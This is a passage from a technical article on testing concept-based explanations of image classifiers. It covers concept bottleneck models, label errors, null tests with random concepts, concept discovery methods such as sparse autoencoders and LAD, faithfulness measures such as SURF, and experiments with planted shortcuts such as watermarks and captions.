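The learned classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to detect faulty concept scores. It can use the "striped" score as long as that score varies consistently with the class, even if it doesn't represent stripes. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the concept layer and the final layer are both linear, they merge into one linear classifier on the original activations. The fixed rule cannot adapt to the detectors' mistakes. With detectors trained on abstract patterns, its accuracy fell from 100% to 21%, and with Grounding DINO's labels it fell to 4%, compared with about 3% for guessing.

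Concept accuracy on the detectors' own images did not reveal the problem either, since the detectors trained on abstract patterns were right 98% of the time on new patterns. Even 85% accuracy on the task, as with Grounding DINO's labels, can be nearly uninformative if most concepts are absent from most images, because a detector that never reports a concept would still be right most of the time.

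The fixed rule can also fail to reveal faulty detectors. Detectors trained on images in which every object had the concept were right only 70% of the time, yet the rule reached 99%. Their vectors pointed in almost exactly the right direction, so the fault is probably in the cut-off between "yes" and "no". A rule that compares scores with one another can be accurate even when that cut-off is wrong. A validity test should therefore cover both the ranking of the scores and the cut-off.

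The vectors from the control with random errors had a cosine similarity of just 0.02 with the reference vectors, but their detectors were 98% accurate. Two concept vectors can therefore both work even when their similarity is low, which also applies to the earlier comparison of ADE20k and Pascal.

Grounding DINO was trained on natural images and had difficulty detecting geometric shapes on a white background, so these percentages don't indicate error rates for photographs. The comparison between the last two columns still applies to photographs, because a learned classifier can compensate for bad detectors on any dataset.

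### Predicting the harm from a change of images

A result from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies models applied to data unlike their training data, puts a limit on how badly a detector can do on new images. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply it to concept data:

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d + \Omega + \lambda$$

Here $J_{\text{task}}$ is the detector's expected error on the images being explained, and $J_{\text{aux}}$ is its expected error on the kind of images it was trained on. The term $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of samples. The term $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single detector for both kinds of image. This error is small if the concept means the same thing in both.

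A researcher can estimate $\hat d$, the distance between the two collections, by training a second classifier to tell which collection an image came from. If this classifier has an error rate of $\epsilon$, then $\hat d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$. When the collections are indistinguishable, the classifier can only guess, so $\epsilon = 0.5$ and the distance is 0. The measure is attractive in practice because it doesn't require concept labels for the new images.

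The bound is often too loose to be a useful guarantee. Suppose a detector is wrong on 2% of its own images and the second classifier mistakes the source of 10% of images. Then $\hat d = 1.6$, and the upper bound on the detector's task error is at least 82%. If the collections are perfectly distinguishable, as web pictures and medical scans may well be, the bound is at least 100% and rules out no error rate.

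The distance is more useful for ranking possible sources of concept data. Across pairs of the four Elements sources, its correlation with the detectors' actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9. Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the test with bird photographs from CUB and images from Broden and found a correlation above 0.85. But two collections give only four pairings of source and target. The concepts also did not match exactly, since CUB's "upperparts" had to stand in for Broden's "body", and this mismatch makes it less safe to assume that $\lambda$ is small.

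In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge found that slight, even invisible, changes to a concept's example images can considerably change an explanation while the classifier stays the same. Random noise can also have this effect.

### Random and systematic label errors

If the images are right but a model supplies the labels, the type of error matters as much as the number of errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues derive the condition for a linear detector with a standard loss. Write $f(x)$ for the activations of an image, $\hat c(x)$ for the detector's output, $\tilde c(x)$ for the machine label and $c(x)$ for the true one. Training on machine labels stops when the detector's remaining errors no longer vary with the activations:

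$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat c(x) - \tilde c(x)) \otimes f(x)\right] = 0$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that each concept's error is multiplied by each activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. The detector would also be the best one for the true labels if the same expression were zero with $c$ in place of $\tilde c$. The error can be split into two parts, $\hat c - c = (\hat c - \tilde c) + (\tilde c - c)$. The first part contributes nothing, by the equation above, which leaves

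$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde c(x) - c(x)) \otimes f(x)\right]$$

This is zero if the machine labels are correct. It is also zero if their errors are unrelated to anything the network represents.

A labelling model makes a systematic error if, for example, it reports "boat" for every picture that contains water. Its errors all occur on pictures of water without boats, so they correlate with the activations that represent water, and the detector learns to use those activations. Training the detector on more pictures labelled this way reinforces the error.

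Random errors have a different effect. If someone flips a quarter of the labels at random, an image with a boat has the label "boat" three times in four, and an image without one has it one time in four. The ideal detector then outputs 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0, and a cut-off at 0.5 still separates the two. Strictly speaking, such flips don't satisfy the condition, because every error on a boat image is a missing label and every error on any other image is a false one. But they only bring the scores closer together and don't move the boundary, which is why detectors trained with 25% random errors still reached 98% accuracy on Elements.

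Copying labels from the species introduces harmful systematic errors. When a branch hides a goldfinch's belly and the image is still labeled "yellow belly", the error occurs only for species with yellow bellies, and a bird classifier's activations are designed to represent species. Individual crowdworkers' careless mistakes may do less harm, even if there are more of them.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested for systematic errors by measuring how strongly each model's label errors correlate with the network's activations. CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all made systematic errors on Elements and on the first 50 attributes of CUB. The measure is less reliable for choosing between models. Grounding DINO scored slightly better than the other two (an average correlation of 0.142, against 0.152 and 0.155), but the fixed rule did far worse with its labels. The measure also requires the true labels,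 whose absence was the reason for using a model.

### Similar images without shared samples or labels

These experiments conflict less than they seem to, because "using the same data" can mean using the same kind of image, the same individual images, or labels derived from the same source. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing concept images that resemble the classifier's training images, and the Elements results support this advice. In the bird audits, however, detectors trained on the classifier's own photographs and labels made serious errors.

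Concept data can use the same kind of image as the task without being circular. On Elements, concept vectors trained on the task's own images were right every time, and the fixed rule worked perfectly with them. The labels recorded what each object looked like, and many classes could share the same colour, shape or texture, so a detector could not succeed by memorising one class. A comparable set for birds would contain new photographs with similar poses and surroundings, labelled by people who record what they see without looking up the species.

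Reusing the individual photographs is also risky because the detector can learn the same accidental patterns as the classifier. New photographs help only if they do not repeat those patterns. In the invented watermark example, another 500 pictures of species A from the same photographer would also have watermarks, so they would be just as misleading as the first set.

*Explaining Explainability* describes the usual way of fitting a concept vector, which is to separate examples of the concept from random images of the kind the classifier sees. If the examples come from a different source than the random images, the vector may partly reflect the difference between the sources rather than the presence of the concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues' test on birds has this weakness, because they took the positive examples from one collection and the negative examples from the other to imitate a developer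 who has no concept labels for the task. This design may cause some of the loss of accuracy that they attribute to a difference between collections.

The distance $\hat d$ does not show whether a difference between collections is harmful or useful. Suppose a network represents only the watermark and the yellow belly, which always occur together in the original collection. A curator makes a better set in which half the birds of each species have the watermark. The best linear classifier for telling the two collections apart is wrong 37.5% of the time, which gives $\hat d = 0.5$ and adds 0.25 to the bound on the detector's error. More photographs from the original source would add nothing to the bound. A developer who chose concept data only by this distance would therefore choose the original photographs, which let a detector rely on the watermark, over the set that could teach it to find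 bellies.

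## Tests with meaningless concepts

A null test compares a model's accuracy using its chosen concepts with its accuracy using meaningless ones. Suppose a post-hoc CBM with 100 bird attributes classifies 74% of photographs correctly. A developer then replaces the attributes with 100 random words, repeats the training and gets 73%. Because the random words did almost as well, the original score is not evidence that the attributes describe the birds or that the detectors find them.

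The real and random vocabularies need the same number of concepts and the same training, since a difference in either can change the accuracy. The developer should also try many random vocabularies, because a single one may score well by chance. If the real vocabulary were no better than another random draw, it would have only a 1 in 100 chance of beating all of 99 random ones.

Failing a null test discredits the score but doesn't show that the concepts are invalid. On the synthetic Elements images, the final classifiers were almost perfect whether the detectors were valid or invalid, so even the valid detectors would have failed a null test based on class accuracy.

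### Random directions in place of concepts

The random-projection proof shows that a classifier can work with meaningless concept vectors, and Schmalwasser and colleagues tested how well such classifiers perform in practice. For CIFAR-100, they built post-hoc CBMs on the image network of a CLIP model but drew the concept vectors at random. They trained only the final linear classifier, with a penalty that favours small and zero weights. They repeated this with increasing numbers of vectors and compared the results with post-hoc CBMs whose concepts came from Broden, ConceptNet or a GPT model.

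As the number of random vectors increased, accuracy rose towards that of a classifier without a concept layer. Named vocabularies of the same size were only marginally more accurate. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, the CUB birds and Elements.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a linear decoder to reconstruct the network's activations from the random scores. Its error fell steadily as they added vectors, which supports the explanation that the final classifier was using the activations and did not need meaningful concepts. The penalty on the weights did not prevent this.

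### Random words in CLIP

Random words had already matched meaningful descriptions in accuracy in a simpler system. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a waffle". Accuracy improves if a language model, GPT-3, supplies descriptions of each class ("which has a round shape") and CLIP averages the picture's similarity to several such phrases. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words, such as "foot loud", and random strings of characters, a method they called WaffleCLIP.

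Across eight datasets, average accuracy was 57.34% with class names alone, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with random text. With two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptions were ahead by 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points.

WaffleCLIP has no trained classifier, so the random text cannot have worked by preserving activations for one. The class name stays in every phrase, and Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging over several versions of the phrase. They also tried using only the best-matching description for each class. This should help if the descriptions matter because they fit the picture, but accuracy fell. Meaningful words did help when they named a broader category, as in "a photo of a food: a waffle". Adding the category names raised the average accuracy with random text to 59.47%.

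CBMs gave similar results. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, earlier studies found that random words could match concepts chosen by people or language models when the number of concepts was at least about half the number of activations.

### Limiting the number of concepts

If random concepts work because there are so many of them, one remedy is to allow fewer. *VLG-CBM* supports this with a bound on how well $k$ random directions can stand in for $d$ activations. Let $w$ be the weights of a linear classifier on the activations, and $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest variance of the activations in any direction. For $k < d$, the best linear classifier on the random scores has an expected squared error of at most

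$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Each extra direction lowers the bound by the same amount. *VLG-CBM* therefore proposes comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for a class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\{W_{ij} \neq 0\}$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $i$. The table gives class accuracy with an average of five concepts per class.

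| Dataset and backbone | Random directions | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

In most rows, the limit clearly separates random directions from named concepts, but in the last row random directions beat the label-free CBM by 15 points, probably because this backbone had already learned to distinguish the bird species. The limit also applies to each class separately, so for each class the final classifier can still choose any five of the 512 random directions, or about 290 billion possible sets.

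Limiting the number of concepts also makes short explanations more complete. Many explanations list only the top five reasons for a prediction, even if the model used others. When the researchers deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed. For three models trained without the limit, between 49% and 98% changed, so a list of their top five concepts would leave out much of what determined the prediction.

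#### When one concept is enough to leak the class

Using few concepts does not prevent circular justification if the concept labels already contain the class. The original VLG-CBM procedure assigns concepts to classes and searches for each concept only in images of its assigned classes. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* tested this by replacing every concept name with nonsense such as "bird pizza" and running the procedure unchanged. The resulting model came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

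If the labelling model searches for "bird pizza" only in photographs of goldfinches, a detector trained on its labels becomes a goldfinch detector. When the researchers searched for every concept in every image, accuracy dropped for both real and random words, and real words gave slightly higher accuracy than random ones when few concepts were allowed. Much of VLG-CBM's lead in the table may therefore come from how it assigns labels.

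The same paper criticises NEC for restricting the vocabulary too much when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of five allows at most 15 concepts in total, even though a class may look quite different from one picture to the next. The paper proposes limiting the number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead. NCC multiplies each concept's score by its weight to get its contribution, then counts how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total, ignoring signs. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4, the count is three. Limiting NCC lets the model use a large vocabulary while relying on only a few concepts for each image. But the paper concedes that models trained on random words still do much better than chance under this limit.

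### Concepts discovered inside the network

Other methods find the concepts first and name them later. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) compares seven such methods, which search a network's activations for recurring patterns. These methods can reveal that a classifier responds to a watermark even if nobody had listed "watermark" as a concept.

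Clustering is the simplest technique. An early method called ACE cuts images into segments of several sizes, passes each segment through the network and groups segments with similar activations. The usual algorithm, K-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its segments and repeats. A centre can then serve as a concept vector. The analyst names it by looking at its segments, which is easy if they all show car wheels. But each segment belongs to only one cluster, so a segment with both a wheel and a headlight cannot count as an example of both.

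Non-negative matrix factorisation allows such mixtures. It takes a table $A$ of activations, with a row for each image region and a column for each activation, and approximates it as $A \approx UW^\top$, where no entry of $U$ or $W$ is negative. The columns of $W$ are concept vectors, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one region. For example, a region with activations $(4,2,3)$ contains two units of the concept $(2,1,0)$ and one unit of $(0,0,3)$. Because the method can only add concepts, not subtract them, it tends to find parts of objects. ICE and CRAFT, two popular methods, work this way. They can't be used where a network's activations are negative, as in vision transformers.

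A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to rebuild the activations $a$ from a hidden layer $h$ in which most entries are zero:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_E^\top(a - b_D) + b_E\right), \qquad \hat a = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to minimise $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$. The second term penalises large and numerous entries in $h$. Ideally, each hidden unit then responds to one concept, and its column of $W_D$ is that concept's vector. In the bird network that *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* studied, an image activated about 8 of the autoencoder's 512 units on average.

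### When one model supplies the names and the labels

Concepts discovered in a network do not come with names. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* uses GPT-4.1, a multimodal model, to name them. GPT-4.1 receives ten images that strongly activate a hidden unit and ten that do not, and proposes a name for the difference. It then labels about 1,000 images for each concept, using the 25 images that activate the unit most as a reference. A new concept detector is trained on these labels and scored against GPT-4.1's labels for test images.

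A wrong name can go undetected through all these steps. Suppose a unit responds to the watermark, but GPT-4.1 names it "yellow belly" because the birds in the example images have yellow bellies. GPT-4.1 then labels similar birds "yellow belly", the detector learns to reproduce those labels, and the test confirms that it does. According to the paper, high scores show only that the concepts are consistent and learnable.

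To test whether the reference images can mislead GPT-4.1, the researchers replaced 5 of the 25 with images of an unrelated concept. GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 23.2% of the 293 images that showed the unrelated concept but not the named one, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negative images. The difference was not statistically significant, but 293 images are too few to rule out an effect of several percentage points. The experiment also doesn't cover the watermark case, in which all the reference images share the misleading feature.

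The concept score can depend heavily on the labelling model. When the researchers used the open model InternVL3.5 for both naming and labelling, the bird model's average concept score fell from 90% to 74%, where 50% is chance. Its class accuracy, averaged over several limits on the number of concepts, barely changed (74.2% and 74.0%). InternVL3.5 also produced different names, so the two concept scores cover different vocabularies. A better check would keep the names fixed and have people, or a model that took no part in the naming, label the test images.

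### Names fixed before the search

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) presents Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which tries to make discovered concepts both named and faithful. LAD reverses the usual order by fixing the names before searching for the vectors. For each class, a language model generates 25 phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. CLIP then measures how well each phrase fits each part of an image, using copies of the image that each have a small red circle drawn in a different place.

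These measurements form a table $S$, with a row for each place and a column for each phrase. LAD keeps $S$ fixed and finds the vectors that best reconstruct the classifier's activations:

$$\min_{W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - SW^\top\rVert^2$$

For a new image, the method keeps $W$ fixed and calculates how much of each vector the activations contain. It leaves the original classifier unchanged, which is an advantage over CBMs.

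Akash and colleagues judge faithfulness by adding the most important concepts to see whether the prediction returns, and by deleting them to see whether it gets worse. Higher scores are better on both tests. On 500 ImageNet classes, LAD scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion, while FACE, which does not name its concepts, scored 0.952 and 0.939. On retinal photographs, LAD scored higher than FACE for deletion, 0.954 against 0.863.

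When Akash and colleagues let ordinary matrix factorisation learn the coefficients in $S$ instead of taking them from CLIP, the ImageNet deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that the language steers the method towards vectors that matter to the classifier. The experiment shows that CLIP's measurements change which vectors the method finds, but it does not test whether the words have to be the right ones. CLIP would also produce a map for "foot loud", and that map could vary across the image in ways that help to reconstruct the activations. Repeating the procedure with random words would directly test whether the choice of words matters.

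LAD also ranks each class's phrases by how well they match images of that class, so an explanation is even more likely to sound right regardless of what the classifier used.

### Problems with deleting concepts

Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests, which provide part of LAD's evidence, do not properly measure faithfulness. First, it is unclear how to delete a concept. A common method sets the concept's score to zero, but zero may not mean that the concept is absent, and the change may also affect other concepts.

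The second difficulty is that deletion can produce activations that no real image would cause. Suppose every photograph of a car activates both the "wheel" and "window" vectors. Deleting "wheel" then produces a combination that never occurred in training, and the output may reveal little about how the network uses wheels in ordinary photographs. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its use of undesirable features on realistic inputs.

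These objections mean that a large drop in the class score can have more than one cause, but a deletion can still be informative.

### SURF and the linear surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja's alternative, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), tests whether someone could calculate the network's output from the explanation. They require this calculation, called a surrogate, to be simple, because a complicated one would itself need explaining. SURF does not alter the image or its activations.

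For a network that reduces each image to one vector of activations $h$, the surrogate for class $i$ is

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, P(h;V_i)_k$$

$V_i$ contains the class's $K$ concept vectors, $P(h;V_i)_k$ is the image's score for concept $k$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is that concept's importance in the explanation. If "whiskers" scores 3 with importance 2 and "pointy ears" scores 1 with importance 1, the surrogate's score for "cat" is 7. If the network has separate activations for different places in the image, the surrogate computes this weighted sum at each place and adds up the results.

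SURF compares these results with the network's own output using two measures. The first is the average absolute error in the scores of all classes. The second, the probability error, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, averaged over images, and ranges from 0 to 1. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for an image and the surrogate gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the probability error for that image is 0.1.

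#### Testing the measures with random explanations

Kumar and Ahuja then gave SURF and two earlier measures a null test of their own. They used a network trained to recognise 101 kinds of object and three explanations of its final layer:

- The perfect explanation uses the layer's own weights, with one vector per class and the vector's length as its importance.
- The second keeps the directions of these vectors but makes their importances random.
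- The third makes both the vectors and their importances random.

A good measure should give the perfect explanation the best score and the fully random one the worst. The earlier measures, from ICE and ConceptSHAP, reconstruct the network's activations from the concept scores and pass them through its final layer. ConceptSHAP's measure trains an extra network with about a million parameters for the reconstruction, and the researchers tried two ways of training it. Each table cell shows how often the surrogate chose the same class as the original network, followed by the probability error.

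| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP, trained to classify | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |
| ConceptSHAP, trained to match class scores | 6.1%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 | 6.1%, 0.883 |
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

ICE's measure does not use the importances, so randomizing them did not change its score. The first version of ConceptSHAP's measure rated the random explanation far above the perfect one. The random explanation's average error in the class scores was 168, against 2 for the perfect explanation, but anyone who checked only the chosen class would have missed this. SURF was the only measure that ranked the explanations correctly.

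The test somewhat favours SURF because its formula has the same form as the network's final layer, so that layer's own weights are guaranteed a perfect score. The probability error also depends heavily on scale. With random importances, the surrogate still chose the right class 97.5% of the time, but its probability error was almost as high as the fully random explanation's. Random importances probably made the class scores too small, which would spread the probabilities more evenly without changing the top class.

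#### How popular methods scored

Kumar and Ahuja next used SURF to compare the seven discovery methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. The last row repeats the fully random explanation from the previous test, which had only one vector per class, so it is only roughly comparable to the others.

| Explanation | Error in class scores | Probability error | Same class as network |
|---|---|---|---|
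| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Fully random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. Four had a larger error in the class scores than the random explanation in the last row. Most still chose the right class, so whether they count as faithful depends on how much the other classes matter.

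Many of these methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class, and their scores for other images can be badly wrong. Accounting for the "cat" score alone may not explain why the network chose "cat", because whiskers, for example, may raise the scores for "cat" and "fox" equally. Kumar and Ahuja are right to include the other classes, although an explanation that fails for "teapot" may still be useful for telling cats from foxes.

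Only MCD and HU-MCD, which represent a concept by several directions instead of one, improved steadily as concepts were added, and their improvement levelled off. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated.

Deletion tests and SURF's probability error can rank the same methods differently. In Akash and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, CRAFT had a much better deletion score than ICE (0.808 against 0.545). ICE does better than CRAFT on SURF's probability error, although the two teams used different networks and numbers of concepts.

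SURF applies only to the final layer, where the class scores are weighted sums of the activations. Later layers transform earlier activations in more complicated ways, so a weighted sum of concepts from an earlier layer could fail even if the network used exactly those concepts. This is a serious limitation for explanations of textures or small parts, which a network may process well before its final layer.

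### Networks with random weights

A different null test keeps the explanation method and randomises the classifier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the idea for heat maps. If a map stays the same when random weights replace the trained ones, it cannot explain what the network learned. The book adds that the map may still carry some meaning, because an untrained image network with a trained final layer still classifies better than chance. But the map should change noticeably as more weights become random, and Grad-CAM's maps do.

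Several studies of concepts inside networks include untrained networks for comparison. In *Look, Listen and Learn* (2017), an image network trained on video and sound had units with a strong preference for 10 of 34 kinds of action, while an untrained network had such a unit for one kind. With a looser threshold, the numbers rose to 23 and 4. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in language models. It found none in untrained versions of two models and 11 in an untrained version of a third.

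*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared untrained versions of 79 image network designs and found that they shared dimensions at a level far above chance. The networks' structure and the images themselves may explain some of this overlap.

The right baseline for a concept detector is its accuracy on an untrained copy of the network. A detector for "yellow" might do well on both networks, since even random weights can preserve a lot of information about colour. The detector could still be valid, but its accuracy would not show that the classifier had learned to use yellow.

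### What a good result leaves open

If a vocabulary clearly beats the same number of random words, the choice of words affected the score. If an explanation beats random vectors on SURF, its vectors and importances contain information about the final layer. Neither result shows that the names are correct, because a circular explanation can also beat a random one.

The perfect explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's test has one vector per class, taken from the classifier itself, and SURF never uses the vector's name. In the invented watermark example, the vector for species A would point towards the watermark. An analyst could call it "yellow belly" and still get an error of zero, far better than any random vector. Random words are also a weak comparison for a vocabulary of bird parts, because a detector that recognises the species can outperform them without detecting bellies at all.

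## Tests with planted answers and edited concepts

Comparing an explanation with a known fact about the classifier is a harder test than using random words. Researchers can plant a cue, such as a watermark, in the training images and confirm that the classifier uses it. They can also change one concept, in the picture or inside the model, and record the effect on the output.

### Planted captions, dogs and backgrounds

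Kim and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in their TCAV paper. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on captions with a different error rate. At a rate of zero, every picture of a cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At 30%, about three pictures in ten had a random word such as "rabbit" instead. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network could classify from the picture alone.

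They then calculated TCAV scores for the picture and for the caption. All four networks could recognise cabs without captions, and the picture had a high score in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and the picture's TCAV score rose with it. Heat maps of the same networks were much less informative. Fifty people recruited online looked at the maps and rated the importance of the picture and the caption. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

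Accuracy without captions is only an approximate measure of which cue the network uses, because a network that can use either cue would still do well without captions, even if the caption normally affects its output. The researchers also named both cues in advance, so the experiment does not show whether TCAV would have alerted anyone to a caption they had not thought of.

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a larger test called BAM. They pasted objects from 10 categories into scenes from 10 categories, making 100,000 images, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When the objects were removed, the first network could only guess, but the second did no worse. A good explanation method should therefore give the object more importance in the first network than in the second. Yang and Kim score the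 difference in the object's importance between the two networks, because a method that rated everything unimportant would otherwise look good on the second.

They also trained ten scene classifiers on sets of pictures that differed in how well a pasted dog predicted the scene. The dog appeared in every picture of a bamboo forest. In the first training set it appeared in no other kind of scene, and in the last it appeared in all ten kinds, so it carried no information about the scene. Removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% for the first classifier, but only from 95% to 93% for the last. Of the methods tested, TCAV tracked the size of this drop most closely, just ahead of Grad-CAM. Some heat maps hardly changed from one classifier to the next, and guided backpropagation outlined the dog every time.

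To plant a cue for CBMs, Koh and colleagues cut birds out of the CUB photographs and gave each species its own type of background, so that all robins might appear against the sky. They reassigned the backgrounds in the test pictures. An ordinary network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the CBMs misclassified 48% to 50%. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to species sharing concepts, so that each concept appears against several backgrounds in training. But the CBMs also made about twice as many concept errors as on the original photographs (7% against 3%). The cutting and pasting may have caused some of this increase, but the increase suggests that the concept detectors had partly learned the backgrounds too.

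### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

In practice, nobody tells the user which cue to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this situation with three planted cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand x-rays, grading knee x-rays and naming dog breeds. Each cue accompanied one class in training.

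They first checked that the classifier had learned the cue. Write $\tilde x$ for the image $x$ with the cue added. Their score is

$$P\big(f(\tilde x)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big)$$

which is the share of images outside class $j$ that move into it when the cue is added. They kept classifiers that scored above 0.85 as examples of reliance on the cue, and classifiers below 0.1 for every cue as normal ones.

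They then compared the explanations of the two kinds of classifier. They checked whether the explanations identify the cue in images that contain it, and whether the explanations differ on images without the cue, which are all that an unsuspecting user would look at. They also checked whether the explanations attribute predictions to the cue when the classifier doesn't use it.

When the researchers supplied the cues as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur. It gave few false alarms, whereas the four heat-map methods gave false alarms because they tended to highlight a visible tag whether or not the classifier relied on it. When the researchers compared only the TCAV scores of ordinary concepts, such as clinical signs, a statistical test found no difference between normal classifiers and those that used a cue. This does not establish that there was no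 difference, but a user who read only the clinical concepts would have had no warning that a classifier used a cue.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether dog-breed classifiers should be deployed, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only some of the participants that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. The table gives the median ratings. "Influence" means a list of the training images that most affected a prediction.

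| Explanation | Not told, normal classifier | Not told, classifier uses cue | Told, normal classifier | Told, classifier uses cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who knew about the possible cue and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. The uninformed participants who saw heat maps or TCAV scores rated it one point lower than the normal classifier, so the explanations may have made them more cautious, but their median rating of 3 would not have stopped a deployment. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that can compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues more optimistically that some of them may be effective.

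One remedy is to let a model propose the concepts. *S²COPE* (2026) tried this on almost 30,000 skin images in which coloured calibration patches tend to accompany benign lesions. Its concept generator had no information about the patches, but it produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "round sticker-like texture". The researchers used these concepts to filter out images with patches, then retrained the classifier. Adding a patch to a correctly classified malignant lesion caused an error 74.9% of the time before the filtering and 59.9% after retraining. The researchers used patch labels to choose which groups of concepts to filter on, so someone still had to know that the patches were a problem.

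### Measuring degrees of reliance

Recent experiments test newer concept methods by varying the strength of a planted cue, as Yang and Kim did with the dog. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a shortcut to the training images at 11 rates, from 0% to 100%. As the rate rises, the classifier depends more on the shortcut and less on real concepts, so an explanation should give real concepts less importance. The paper's own method tracked this change well on two datasets, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82. None of three post-hoc CBM variants did so reliably on both, perhaps because their weights describe a new classifier.

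*ICON decomposition* (2026) plants a microscope lens and a timestamp in pictures of skin lesions. The more often the lens appeared with melanoma in the training pictures, the more the network relied on it to diagnose melanoma. The paper's method, which examines several concepts jointly, assigned the lens more importance as this reliance grew, and almost none when the network had not learned to use it. Ordinary concept detectors and concept vectors, however, flagged artefacts that the network had never learned to use. A detector can evidently find a timestamp in a network's activations even if the timestamp has no effect on the diagnosis.

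This result qualifies TCAV's good record in the older experiments, where it ranked classifiers well by how much they used a cue and gave few false alarms. The artefacts in the skin images were also correlated with other concepts in the audit data, and a concept vector cannot easily separate concepts that occur together.

### Robots and Sudoku boards

A planted cue usually establishes one fact about a classifier. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) instead generate whole datasets for CBMs, so they know every concept and the rule connecting the concepts to the class.

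Their first benchmark consists of pictures of two types of cartoon robot, Glorps and Drents. The robots vary in nine body parts, each with two main forms, and hands and feet also have several subtypes, which gives 7,680 different robots. A program adds points for features such as a round head or pointy feet, subtracts points for knees and elbows, and draws the type at random with a probability that depends on the total. For almost all robots, the total makes the type nearly certain. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, too small for the detectors to recognise knees.

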